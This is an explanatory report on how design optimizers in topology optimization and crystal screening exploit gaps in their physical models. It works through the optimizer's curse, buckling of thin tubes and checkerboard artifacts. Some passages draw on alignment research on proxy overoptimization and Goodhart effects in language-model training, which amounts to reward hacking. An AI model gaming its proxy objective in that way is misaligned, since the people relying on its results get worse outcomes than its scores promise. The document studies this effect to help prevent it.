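# What engineering design software and materials prediction show about optimizers that exploit missing physics

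## How software designs parts and materials from a model

Automated design is the use of software to search for a shape, device or material that performs well according to a mathematical model. Engineers use it to lighten satellite and vehicle parts, and materials scientists use it to look for crystals that nobody has yet made. The software computes how each candidate would behave without building it, keeps the candidates with good scores and alters them to raise the scores further. Every such model simplifies reality, so a search through thousands of candidates can settle on one whose score is high because of the simplification. When that design is built, it performs worse than the model predicted.

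### The parts of a design problem

An automated design problem has design variables, an objective, constraints, an evaluator and a search method. All five appear in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, in which Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for ways to arrange solar cells in three dimensions above a flat roof so that they collect more energy than cells lying flat.

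The design variables are what the search is allowed to change. In Brenner and colleagues' work on solar panels, these were the corner positions of triangular panels. The objective is the quantity to raise or lower, here the energy collected on one June day in Boston. Constraints are limits that every design must meet. The panels had to stay inside a box above the roof and keep their total area under a cap. The evaluator is the simulator, formula or learned model that scores a proposed design. Brenner and colleagues used a program that calculates the sun's position every six minutes, traces a ray from each small patch of panel towards the sun, checks whether another panel blocks it, and adds up the power absorbed over the day. The search method picks the next design to try. Theirs relied on a language model that rewrote the code producing the geometry.

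An engineer's knowledge of roofs, wind and cranes affects the result only if someone has written it into the objective, the constraints or the evaluator.

### Topology optimization

Topology optimization computes where to place material in a region so that a structure performs best for a given amount of material. In the standard problem, the user fixes the region, the supports, the load and the volume of material, and the software searches for the layout with the lowest compliance. Compliance is the applied forces multiplied by the displacements they cause. It measures how much a structure deforms under load, so lower compliance means a stiffer structure.

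A complete program for this problem fits on two or three pages. *A 99 line topology optimization code written in Matlab* (Sigmund, 2001) divides the region into small squares, called finite elements, and gives each one a density ρ between almost 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). These densities are the design variables. One of the paper's example beams has 60 by 20 elements, and so 1,200 design variables. A three-dimensional test beam in *PyTopo3D* (Kim and Kang, 2025) has 8,192.

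A real part is solid or empty at each point, but a yes-or-no choice for thousands of elements is a very hard problem to search. Intermediate densities let the program use calculus instead, and a stiffness rule then makes them unattractive:

E = ρ^p E₀

Here E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material, E is the stiffness of the element, and p is usually about 3. With p = 3, an element at half density uses half the material but has only one eighth of the stiffness. This is inefficient when the total volume is fixed, so the optimizer pushes most elements towards solid or empty. Papadopoulos (2025) explains the penalty this way in *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* and calls p = 3 the typical "magic" choice. SIMP, the name of the method, stands for solid isotropic material with penalization. Ferrari and Sigmund (2020) published a newer version of the code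 in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*. It gives empty elements a tiny stiffness, a billionth of the solid value in their tests, because the equations cannot be solved if some elements have none.

The program starts with the material spread evenly and then repeats a loop.

1. Analysis. It solves KU = F, where F holds the forces, U the displacements and K the stiffness of the whole structure, assembled from all the elements. The compliance is c = UᵀKU.
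2. Sensitivities. For each element it computes how compliance would change if the density rose slightly: ∂c/∂ρ = −p ρ^(p−1) uᵀk₀u, where u holds the displacements of that element's corners and k₀ is the stiffness matrix of a solid element. A single analysis supplies this number for every element, which is why the method copes with thousands of variables.
3. Update. It divides each element's benefit, the fall in compliance, by the price of the added volume and multiplies the density by the square root of that ratio. Hard-working elements gain material and idle ones lose it. The program adjusts the price until the total volume matches the allowance, and it caps how far any density may move in one step.

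Sigmund's version stops when the densities change by less than one percent. Between the second and third steps, it also averages the sensitivities over neighbouring elements, partly to suppress checkerboard patterns, whose stiffness coarse finite elements overestimate.

The loop finds a good layout but does not guarantee the best one. Papadopoulos shows two different final layouts for the same beam with the same settings, and no small change would improve either. The analysis step has a limit that matters more for this report. Its equation, KU = F, describes only a material that deforms in proportion to the load, so in the basic problem a slender strut gets the same score whether or not it would buckle. Kim and Kang list heat and coupled physics as possible extensions of their code.

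### Generative design and other ways to search

Generative design is software that proposes many designs from stated goals and constraints and keeps those that score well. *Designing a User Interface for Generative Design in Augmented Reality* (2025) describes the usual process, in which designers supply high-level objectives and constraints and then explore the alternatives the software returns. For structural parts, the software often uses topology optimization. McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, describes the commercial tools used at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center as built on topology optimization, which is itself built on finite element analysis.

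Chahid, Aretos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation*, redesigned the chassis of a CubeSat, a small satellite, that carries a folding telescope. They marked the connectors as solid material that had to stay and the telescope's space as a region that had to remain empty. They entered the loads, three aluminium alloys and the limits of three manufacturing methods, and asked for the stiffest design under 1.5 kg with no natural vibration frequency below 100 Hz. Cloud computers returned more than 80 designs in under two hours.

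Other tools use evolutionary search. The software keeps a population of designs, scores them, discards the weak ones and makes new candidates by mutating and recombining the rest. The method needs only scores, not sensitivities, so it works with any evaluator. However, it needs many evaluations. Sigmund dismissed such methods for topology problems in 2001 because they took thousands of evaluations even on small meshes.

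Engineers can save computing time by replacing a slow simulator with a fast learned approximation, called a surrogate. *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems* (2026) does this for the mass and displacement of car parts. The framework has no surrogate for stress, so its evolutionary search runs without the stress limit. The engineers compute stress afterwards with the full simulation and keep only the designs that pass. This gap is easy to handle because it is deliberate and known to everyone involved.

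In some systems a language model performs the mutations. *Agentic Architect* (2026) applies this idea to computer chips. Its framework picks a parent design and gives it to the language model with feedback on earlier attempts, and the model writes a changed version. A hardware model rejects versions that exceed the limits on area and power, a simulator scores the others, and the language model receives both the scores and the failures. The search by Brenner and colleagues works in a similar way. They point out that a classical evolutionary algorithm mutates a fixed list of numbers, whereas a language model edits the program that generates the shape, so a single step can replace one kind of structure with another. Their solar search went from a sawtooth roof to a table-like arrangement of two walls and a top within one run of 200 candidates. Such a search can presumably also reach unusual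 designs for which nobody has checked the simulator.

### Predicting new materials

The search for new crystals is set up the same way, with the chemical elements and the positions of the atoms as design variables and stability as the usual first objective. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) explain in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that an unstable crystal can decompose, which makes it useless in a battery or a chip. Their system at Google DeepMind, GNoME, predicted 2.2 million new crystals and labelled 380,000 of them stable.

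Software can propose candidate materials by swapping elements in known crystals or by enumerating arrangements systematically, and *MatLLMSearch* (2025) pairs a language model with evolutionary search. The software then calculates the candidates' energies. The standard method for crystals is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical approximation that works with the density of the electrons instead of tracking every electron's interaction with every other. The usual calculation holds the atoms still, as if at absolute zero. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the GNoME paper, describes the DFT values in the large crystal databases as approximations of physical energies. Because DFT is slow, many projects first screen candidates with machine-learned potentials, which are fast models trained on earlier DFT results.

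A material with a low energy may still be unstable, since the same atoms might have a lower energy in some other arrangement. Researchers check for this with the convex hull, the set of lowest-energy phases at each composition. *Conditional Generative Models Enable Targeted Exploration of MAX Phase Design Space* (2026) describes building the hull by plotting the formation energy of every known compound against its composition and connecting the lowest points.

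Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolt (eV) per atom. The pure elements have a formation energy of zero by definition. A candidate A₃B has a composition halfway between pure A and AB, where the line joining them passes through −0.5 eV per atom. If DFT gives −0.4 eV per atom for the candidate, it lies 0.1 eV per atom above the hull and is predicted to decompose into A and AB. At −0.6 eV per atom, it would lie below the old line and become a new corner of the hull. In general, the decomposition energy is E_d = E_s − Σ xᵢEᵢ, where E_s is the candidate's energy per atom and the sum is the energy per atom of the lowest-energy mixture of competing phases, with each phase weighted by its share xᵢ.

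A candidate's predicted stability depends on which competing phases are in the database. *Climbing the ladder* (2025), a study of copper-lead minerals, notes that a hull becomes more reliable as it gains points. When points are missing, a candidate can look stable only because nobody has computed the phase that would make it unstable. The computed energies also contain errors. Parackal, Trybel and colleagues (2026), in *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery*, put the error of ordinary DFT formation energies at roughly 0.1 eV per atom. Screening projects commonly keep candidates up to 0.05 or 0.1 eV above the hull, a tolerance about as large as the error.

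Further calculations then predict the properties of the remaining candidates, such as conductivity or magnetization. *MatterGen* (2023) reverses this order with a generative model that researchers can steer towards target properties from the start, such as high magnetic density combined with elements that are easy to source.

### Three kinds of gap

A model can mislead a search in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

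Solver error occurs when the equations include an effect but the software computes it wrongly. Generative design tools represent a part as coarse cubes, and McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* warns that this model misses the sharp peaks of stress near bolted joints. The theory of stress is correct, and a finer mesh captures the peaks.

Omitted physics is a real effect that the equations leave out. The usual convex hull leaves out temperature. Chemists have made CrPS₄, yet *Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* (2026) places it 0.03 eV per atom above the zero-temperature hull. Such cases are not rare. *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids* (2018) counts 1,602 compounds that lie above the hull at absolute zero and join it at higher temperatures. More precise DFT at absolute zero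 would still leave out the effect of temperature. In *ORCHID*, Arróyave, Saal and Shin (2026) add that judging whether a compound can be made also requires knowledge of reaction rates and processing routes. Disorder is another common omission, because the usual calculation assigns one element to each site, while many real crystals mix elements at random.

An omitted requirement is something users need that nobody wrote into the objective or the constraints. In his guide, McClelland tells engineers to fill every bolt hole with a marked keep-out zone, because otherwise the software will probably close the hole. A bracket without holes may be stiffer, and the physics behind its score can be correct, but it cannot be bolted to anything.

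A correction, or patch, is a change to the evaluator or the constraints that closes a known gap.

### Exploitation and ordinary misprediction

A search exploits missing physics when search pressure leads it to designs on which the evaluator's error is larger than on typical designs. Detecting exploitation therefore requires comparing the error on ordinary designs with the error on the designs the search returns. A wrong prediction alone is not enough evidence, because the evaluator can be wrong without any search. For example, the zero-temperature hull misplaces CrPS₄ whether or not anyone is searching.

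In the solar study, for example, the simulator computes light and shade but not weight. This omission doesn't affect the score of a panel standing on the roof. But the first search returned panels hanging unsupported in mid-air, where light could pass beneath them, and they scored about four times as high as a flat plate. The missing physics had never mattered before because few people would draw such a design by hand.

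The evidence from crystal screening is less clear. Parackal and colleagues compared their learned potential with DFT on known materials and found an average error of 0.033 eV per atom, with a tendency to underestimate stability. Their screening also produced 2,303 new structures that the potential placed below the hull, but only 631 stayed there when they recomputed them with DFT. So the potential overestimated the stability of nearly three quarters of the selected structures, despite its opposite tendency on known crystals. Selection favours errors in this direction, although the potential may simply be less accurate on unfamiliar structures, however they are chosen. The structures that did not stay below the hull were still close to it, all within 0.025 eV, and Parackal and colleagues count them as having passed.

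### Measuring what is left

Most of these systems are tool-like AI, which proposes designs or answers for people to check and use, and does not act on its own. In the CubeSat workflow, an engineer chooses among the 80 designs, weighing cost and lead time as well as the scores. Chahid and colleagues demonstrated the later steps by picking a 3D-printing design, converting it to editable geometry and running the stress analysis again. The check was warranted because one of the 3D-printing designs had violated its own limit on overhangs. McClelland, quoted on NASA's *Generative Design* page, also wants people to review the output, because the algorithm "can sometimes make structures too thin". People have long disagreed about whether keeping AI in this role is safer. Much depends on the check, because a second analysis with the same equations will repeat any omission in the first.

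An optimizer's contribution should be measured against a baseline, the best design available without it. For a telescope bracket at Goddard, McClelland used the work of two expert engineers over two days. Their best manufacturable version reached 240 Hz of vibration frequency per kilogram, against 740 and 885 for the two generative designs. A third day of human work might have narrowed that gap somewhat. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured gain. After the corrections, the best solar design collected 130 percent more energy in the simulation than a flat panel, but only 2.9 percent more than the proper baseline, an open cube that people had designed in 2012 with the same panel area.

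The retained share is the real gain over the baseline divided by the gain that the uncorrected model predicted:

retained share = real gain / predicted gain

If a model predicts that a bracket will be 40 percent stiffer than the baseline and the finished bracket is 30 percent stiffer, the retained share of the gain is 0.75. A share below zero means the optimized design is worse than the baseline, and a share above one means the model underestimated the gain. The real gain can come from testing the first optimized design, which shows what a user loses by trusting it, or from a new search with the corrected model, which shows how much improvement the optimizer can still find.

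The central question is what share of the predicted gain remains after engineers fix the gaps they know about in the model. If the share is near one, exploitation is a nuisance that takes a few rounds of correction to fix, but if it is near zero, the predicted improvement came mostly from the model's mistakes.

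## Why optimizing an incomplete model favours designs the model misjudges

A design can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it. A search that keeps the highest scores selects for both, so the designs it returns tend to have larger favourable errors than designs an engineer would pick without seeing the scores. The size of this difference varies considerably between random noise, missing attributes and neglected manufacturing flaws, and some imperfect models do no harm.

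### The optimizer's curse

An evaluator that is right on average can still mislead people who use it to choose between options. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*, a study of how managers compare projects. In their simplest illustration, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that alternative expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest introduces a bias.

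The disappointment shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because the winner then depends less on luck. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the numbers behind this claim after finding an error in their simulation, but the corrected numbers show the same pattern.

The same arithmetic applies to a search through 1,000 designs. Let each score be S = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the evaluator's error, and let both be independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.414. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best score averages 3.24 × 1.414 = 4.58. The expected true value behind a score is

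E[V | S] = S × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winning design is worth 2.29 on average. That is 2.29 less than predicted, and it is also less than the value of the best of the 1,000 designs, which averages 3.24.

If engineers improve the evaluator until its error variance is 0.25, the best score falls to 3.62 but the true value of the winning design rises to 2.90, so the predicted result looks worse even though the chosen design is better.

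Measured from the average design, the retained share is the same however many designs are searched, because that number doesn't appear in the fraction. The best of a million designs scores about 6.88 and is worth about 3.44, which is again one half. The share is lower when measured from a stronger baseline. If the user already has a well-tested design worth 1, searching 1,000 designs gives a predicted gain of 3.58 and an actual gain of 1.29, a retained share of 0.36. With a million designs, the share is 0.41.

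Smith and Winkler's remedy is to multiply each score by the fraction above. When all the errors have the same variance, this corrects the expected values without changing the ranking. When the variances differ, it can change which design is chosen. For example, if a conventional design scores 2.5 with error variance 0.25 and an unusual one scores 4 with error variance 3, the corrected values are 2.0 and 1.0, so the conventional design is chosen. The variances are hard to know, however. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole group of alternatives.

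Real searches rarely draw designs independently. Topology optimization moves step by step from one layout to the next, and the model makes most of the same errors on neighbouring layouts. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

### When a few errors are very large

The constant share depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how such errors affect selection. The paper studies language model training, but two of its theorems apply to any score that is a true value plus an error.

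In the first of these theorems, the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected designs falls back to the average of all designs, so selection no longer helps. A score of 80 could come from a true value near 80 or an error near 80. If true values are normally distributed, a true value near 80 is practically impossible, while an error that large is only rare, so such a high score is evidence of a large error.

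Rerunning the 1,000 designs with such errors means keeping V as before and drawing X from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its variance is still 1. The winner now scores about 8.3 and is worth about 0.65. In a search through a million designs, the winner scores about 81 but is worth about 0.06, so the longer search returns a worse design. The retained share falls from 0.08 to less than 0.001. An engineer who knew only the variance of the errors could not tell this evaluator from the earlier one.

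The matching positive theorem assumes independent errors whose tails thin out faster than any exponential. If true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected designs then grows without limit as the required score rises. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice. They give a case in which every error is normal and averages zero at each true value, yet selection fails. The evaluator measures very good and very bad designs perfectly and makes errors only on mediocre ones, those with V between −1 and 1. Nearly all of the highest scores then belong to mediocre designs with large positive errors. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0, but it is actually 1, because a better mediocre design needs a smaller error to reach a high score. The share of the predicted gain that is real still goes to zero.

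Errors in engineering software are closer to this last case than to independent noise. A simulator that ignores buckling is accurate for stocky parts and wrong for slender ones, and its error is the same each time it evaluates the same part.

### Attributes that the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed what happens when the objective omits something the user values. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the user's utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute requires less of another. The optimizer receives a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

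Their first theorem states that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could raise the score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one the score includes, so the state would not be final.

Reaching the minimum is not always bad. Suppose that a part has stiffness a and durability b, measured on scales where zero is only a reference level, and that a + b can be at most 10. The user's loss is e^(−a) + e^(−b), so both attributes matter and each extra unit helps less than the one before. The existing part has a = 2 and b = 8, with a loss of 0.136. The best possible part has 5 of each and a loss of 0.013. An optimizer that sees only stiffness drives durability to its floor:

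| Lowest possible durability | Final stiffness | User's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.021 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 15 | 148 |

The user gains from the incomplete objective when the floor is 4, but with the lower floors would have been better off keeping the old part.

The second theorem applies when, for every u, the set of feasible states that give the user utility of at least u is compact (closed and limited in extent). Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility to any chosen level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimized along some path without the guaranteed loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition is met when attributes contribute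 separately to utility and to resource use, each unit always uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero. The durability example has all these properties.

Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to engineering. The first is that losses can grow without limit, but many physical attributes have a floor. A strut's strength cannot fall below zero, so the loss from one weak strut is limited, although it may still include the collapse of a building. Cost and production time, however, can rise without limit. The second assumption is that all the attributes compete, but in practice some rise together. Stiffening a bracket without adding mass usually raises its natural vibration frequency, so leaving frequency out of the objective might do no damage.

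The theorem applies most directly to omitted requirements. It also applies to omitted physics if the missing attribute is resistance to a kind of failure the evaluator doesn't compute. Buckling is the oldest example.

### Optimization as a source of instability

A slender structure in compression can fail by buckling, which means it suddenly bends sideways or crumples at a stress far below the strength of its material. Buckling often has more than one mode. A column built from thin plates can bow along its whole length, or its plates can ripple locally. Making the column wider with the same amount of metal raises the load at which it bows and lowers the load at which its plates ripple. The column fails at the lower of the two loads, so its calculated strength is greatest where they are equal. Optimization therefore tends to produce designs whose different failure modes occur at the same load.

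The British engineer J.M.T. Thompson drew attention to the danger in 1972 in a paper titled *Optimization as a generator of structural instability*, and followed it with *Dangers of structural optimization*, written with Giles Hunt, in 1974. Their argument built on the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter, who, as TU Delft's *Influence of imperfections on the buckling load* recounts, explained in his 1945 doctoral thesis how small undulations and variations in thickness change the load at which a structure buckles. For a structure with a single buckling shape that becomes unstable as soon as it appears, Koiter's theory gives

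(1 − s)^(3/2) = (3√3 / 2) × √(−b) × δ × s

Here s is the failure load divided by the buckling load of the perfect structure, δ is the size of the imperfection relative to the wall thickness, and b is a negative number that depends on the structure. With b = −1, an imperfection of one percent of the wall thickness removes about 8 percent of the strength, and one of ten percent removes about 32 percent. Small imperfections remove more strength relative to their size than large ones do, so tighter manufacturing helps less than one might hope.

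When two buckling modes coincide, they can make a structure sensitive to imperfections even if neither mode would alone. A teaching slide titled *buckling of perfect and imperfect configurations that exhibit modal interaction* describes the mechanism for a stiffened plate. A slightly crooked plate bends as soon as it is loaded. The bending adds compression on one side, where the skin buckles early and loses stiffness, which lets the whole plate bend further.

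Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, traces the early evidence to a model column studied by van der Neut. Its overall buckling mode was neutral, and its plates could carry more load after they buckled, yet the combination was sensitive to imperfections for certain ratios of the two buckling loads. Later calculations reduced some estimates of the loss of strength. Early studies of truss columns, for example, had overstated it by treating each bay of the long members separately. Equal buckling loads make the predicted strength unreliable, but Byskov points out that this "naive" design may still be the strongest available once imperfections are taken into account.

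### A thin tube in compression

A single tube is simple enough to show the problem by hand. Suppose a tubular aluminium strut must be 4 metres long and have 1.5 cm² of metal in its cross-section, which gives it a mass of about 1.6 kg. Its ends are free to rotate, and the aluminium's stiffness, E, is 70 GPa. The only design variable is the tube's radius, r, and the objective is to maximize the compressive load the strut can carry. The baseline design has a radius of 40 mm.

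The simplest evaluator includes only column buckling, in which the whole tube bows sideways:

P_column = π² E I / L², with I = A r² / 2 for a thin wall

L is the length, A is the area of metal, and I measures the cross-section's resistance to bending. The load grows with the square of the radius and is 5.2 kN at a radius of 40 mm. It has no maximum, so the optimizer enlarges the tube without limit. Because the amount of metal is fixed, the wall thickness t = A / (2πr) shrinks as the radius grows.

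In practice, a user would cap the radius, perhaps to fit the available space. With a cap of 150 mm, the software returns exactly 150 mm and predicts 73 kN. The wall is then 0.16 mm thick, not much thicker than a sheet of paper.

A thin wall crumples. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) gives the stress at which a perfect cylinder's wall buckles as 0.605 E t / r, which for this tube means

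P_wall = 0.605 E A² / (2π r²)

This load falls with the square of the radius. The optimizer stops at r = 82.7 mm, where the two curves cross and the predicted load for both modes is 22.2 kN, more than four times the baseline.

Real cylinders are not perfect. Experiments from the late 1920s onwards found buckling loads as low as 10 percent of the theoretical value, and they varied widely even between nominally identical cylinders that the same researcher tested. NASA's engineers therefore multiply the theoretical stress by a knockdown factor, which they drew as a lower bound under most of the test results:

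γ = 1 − 0.901 (1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = √(r/t) / 16

At a radius of 82.7 mm, the wall is 0.29 mm thick, r/t is 287 and the allowance γ is 0.41, which reduces the load from 22.2 kN to 9.1 kN. If the optimizer includes the allowance from the start, it chooses a radius of 68.6 mm and reaches 15.3 kN.

| Design | Radius (mm) | Wall (mm) | Column buckling (kN) | Ideal wall buckling (kN) | Wall buckling with allowance (kN) |
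|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 0.60 | 5.2 | 94.8 | 60.6 |
| Optimum with column buckling only, capped | 150 | 0.16 | 72.9 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Optimum with ideal wall buckling | 82.7 | 0.29 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 9.1 |
| Optimum with allowance | 68.6 | 0.35 | 15.3 | 32.2 | 15.3 |

If we treat the allowance as the truth, the capped design is weaker than the baseline, with a retained share of about −0.05. The design optimized with perfect walls keeps 0.23 of its predicted gain. Searching again with the corrected model finds a tube that achieves 0.59 of that same predicted gain. This recovers nearly half of the loss, and the tube is nearly three times as strong as the baseline.

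The example also meets the test for exploitation, which is that the model's error is larger on the returned designs than on ordinary ones. At 40 mm the model with ideal walls is correct, because column buckling governs with or without the allowance. At 82.7 mm it overestimates the strength by a factor of 2.4. The search moved towards thinner walls, where γ is smaller, and used up the spare wall strength that had made the flaws harmless in the baseline.

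These figures assume that the load acts exactly along the axis, that the tube is weightless and straight, and that the aluminium stays elastic. The last assumption is reasonable, since the highest stress at the two later optima is about 150 MPa, below the yield strength of common structural alloys. The NASA factor is less certain, because the tubes are around 50 times as long as their radius, and NASA urges caution above a ratio of 5, where tests have not verified the factor. The wall formula also ignores the interaction between wall and column buckling, which could make both coincident designs weaker than the table shows. However, the factor is based on tests from the 1930s to the 1960s, and modern aerospace-quality cylinders usually perform better.

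A single allowance also doesn't capture how irregular the effect is. Yang and Schneider (2026), in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, computed the buckling of a thin cylinder with one smooth dent. With a dent half as deep as the wall is thick, the cylinder buckled when the load had squeezed its ends together by 56 percent of the distance that classical theory predicts for a perfect cylinder. In the 82.7 mm tube, such a dent would be about 0.14 mm deep. Their cylinder has its own proportions and clamped ends, so the percentage doesn't apply directly to the tube.

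Yang and Schneider also found that worse-looking dents can be safer. With the depth equal to the wall thickness, and at half the classical end-shortening, the cylinder buckled only if the dent's size was between 0.82 and 0.99 of a characteristic buckle width, and survived both smaller and larger dents. Small changes in the dent's shape switched the cylinder from one kind of instability to another, which made its strength change abruptly. An optimizer that tests every candidate against one assumed dent might therefore find a tube that resists that dent but fails with a shallower one.

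The reoptimized tube has a milder form of the earlier design's weakness, because its column buckling load and its wall buckling load after NASA's reduction factor are both 15.3 kN. Reducing the radius to 60 mm would lower the calculated strength by about a quarter, to 11.7 kN, but the wall could carry 21.8 kN even with NASA's factor applied. That would leave a wide margin for anything the factor doesn't cover, and the tube would still be more than twice as strong as the baseline.

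### Highly optimized tolerance

Physicists found a similar trade-off in systems unrelated to buckling. Carlson and Doyle (1999), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, modelled a forest as a 32-by-32 grid in which each site either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one site, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring sites. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards.

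If trees grow at random, the yield rises with planting density until the trees link up into one large cluster that a single spark can destroy. Carlson and Doyle instead planted one tree at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. The forest grew past that density and still reached yields above 0.9. Its trees stood in compact blocks separated by firebreaks, with smaller blocks where sparks were more common.

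This forest withstands the fires it was designed for but is extremely sensitive to anything else. One misplaced tree in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next block. If sparks begin to fall evenly over the whole grid, they often hit the large blocks that the optimizer left unprotected because sparks there used to be rare. Neither change would matter much in a random forest. As with the tube, Carlson and Doyle suggest that engineers can give up some of the peak yield to protect against flaws.

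The paper is best known for another claim, that such optimization explains why the sizes of disasters so often follow a power law. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that the derivation gets its power law only by assuming other power laws first. This objection does not affect the result about fragility, and Carlson and Doyle themselves call the power laws the least important feature of their model. They also say that the model does not realistically represent any specific system. It is therefore weak evidence about bridges or satellites, but it does show that fragility can appear without unusual physics, as long as the optimizer removes every protection that has no use in the model.

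### When an imperfect model does no harm

An error that leaves the ranking of designs unchanged doesn't affect the choice. If a simulator overstates every strength by 20 percent, the strongest design still wins, and it retains 1/1.2, or 0.83, of its predicted strength. Pessimistic errors are safe too, though they can waste material. NASA engineers complain that the old knockdown factors make some modern rockets heavier than necessary.

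An omission is also harmless while it has no effect on the designs that the search can reach. If the tube's radius is capped at 60 mm instead of 150 mm, the evaluator that includes only column buckling returns 60 mm and predicts 11.7 kN. NASA's allowance for the wall doesn't reduce that figure, so the retained share is 1. The limit of this harmless region is easy to calculate for a tube, but much harder to find for a layout with thousands of design variables.

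Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing a proxy with missing attributes still improves the user's utility under either of two sets of conditions. The first result requires the optimizer to keep every omitted attribute at its present value, and the proxy to match the user's utility in the remaining attributes. Every gain in the proxy score is then a gain in utility, but it is hard to hold constant an attribute that nobody has thought to list. The second result does not require listing the omitted attributes, but it applies only near the starting point. It assumes that the optimizer sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as this benefits the listed ones, and that the proxy contains the attributes that matter most to the user at present. Small improvements in the score are then real improvements. As the design moves away from the starting point, other attributes become more important,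 and the user has to revise the proxy before the next step.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however small the permitted mismatch between a proxy and the true values, some proxy within that limit leads to catastrophe when optimized. The paper describes the proxy in its proof as "not particularly natural" and notes that many others are harmless. Still, the theorem means that a model's average accuracy alone can't guarantee that optimizing it is safe. An engineer also needs to know where the model's errors lie and whether the search can reach them.

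## Recomputing optimized structures with better solvers and more physics

The easiest way to find out whether a search has exploited its model is to reanalyse the finished design with a better model. A finer mesh can reveal solver errors, but to detect the effects of omitted physics, engineers have to add that physics to the second analysis. They have done both for topology-optimized structures and found errors ranging from a few percent to a factor of a hundred million.

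### Checkerboards

Topology optimization still tends to fill parts of a design with a checkerboard of alternating solid and empty elements unless programmers guard against it. A real plate made this way would fall apart, because solid squares that meet only at a corner have no material between them to carry a load. *STORX* (2026), a MATLAB framework for topology optimization, attributes the pattern to the standard four-node element, which predicts an artificially high stiffness for this layout.

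The error arises in four steps.

1. The program computes displacements only at the four corners of each square, called nodes. Everywhere else in the square, it interpolates between them.
2. Squares that share a node are joined there. Force passes from one to the other as if through an unbreakable pin, although the area of contact is zero.
3. Suppose that someone stretches the whole checkerboard evenly. Each solid square then carries the same stress as it would in a solid plate, and it pulls on its nodes. Two solid squares meet diagonally at every node, and their pulls are equal and opposite. The forces balance everywhere, so the program accepts the even stretch as the solution.
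4. Half of the squares carry the full stress and the other half carry none. The average stress, and therefore the computed stiffness, is half that of a solid plate, or E₀/2.

A uniform grey region at half density uses as much material as the checkerboard, but the SIMP rule with p = 3 gives it a stiffness of only E₀/8. The checkerboard appears four times as stiff, so the optimizer produces it instead.

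The score is also better than any real structure could achieve. For a flat sheet that is half empty and equally stiff in all directions, the theoretical maximum stiffness is E₀/4. Parallel strips of solid material reach E₀/2, but only along their length, whereas the computed checkerboard has that stiffness in every direction. Real strips can therefore match the checkerboard where the material is pulled one way, but no real structure can match it where the stress acts in several directions. This fits *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2013), which found the pattern in the regions of a cantilever beam with high shear stress.

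The same error occurs in heat conduction. The true conductivity of a fine checkerboard is the geometric mean of the two materials' conductivities. If these are 1 and 0.001, the true value is 0.032, but four-node elements give 0.5, about 16 times the true value. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) reports checkerboards with a large solver error in heat-conduction designs. When the paper included an estimate of the solver's error in the optimization problem, the search produced branching, tree-like conductors instead of checkerboards. The paper adds that more accurate elements, or several elements for each design square, also help because they reduce the solver error.

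### Loose pieces inside an element

Most of the computing time in topology optimization goes into the structural analysis. Multiresolution methods save time by keeping the analysis mesh coarse and dividing each element into smaller cells, or voxels, each with its own density. The design can then contain details that the analysis doesn't resolve. In *QR-patterns*, Gupta, Langelaar and van Keulen (2018) found that optimizers with this freedom produce designs that break up into scattered fragments resembling QR codes.

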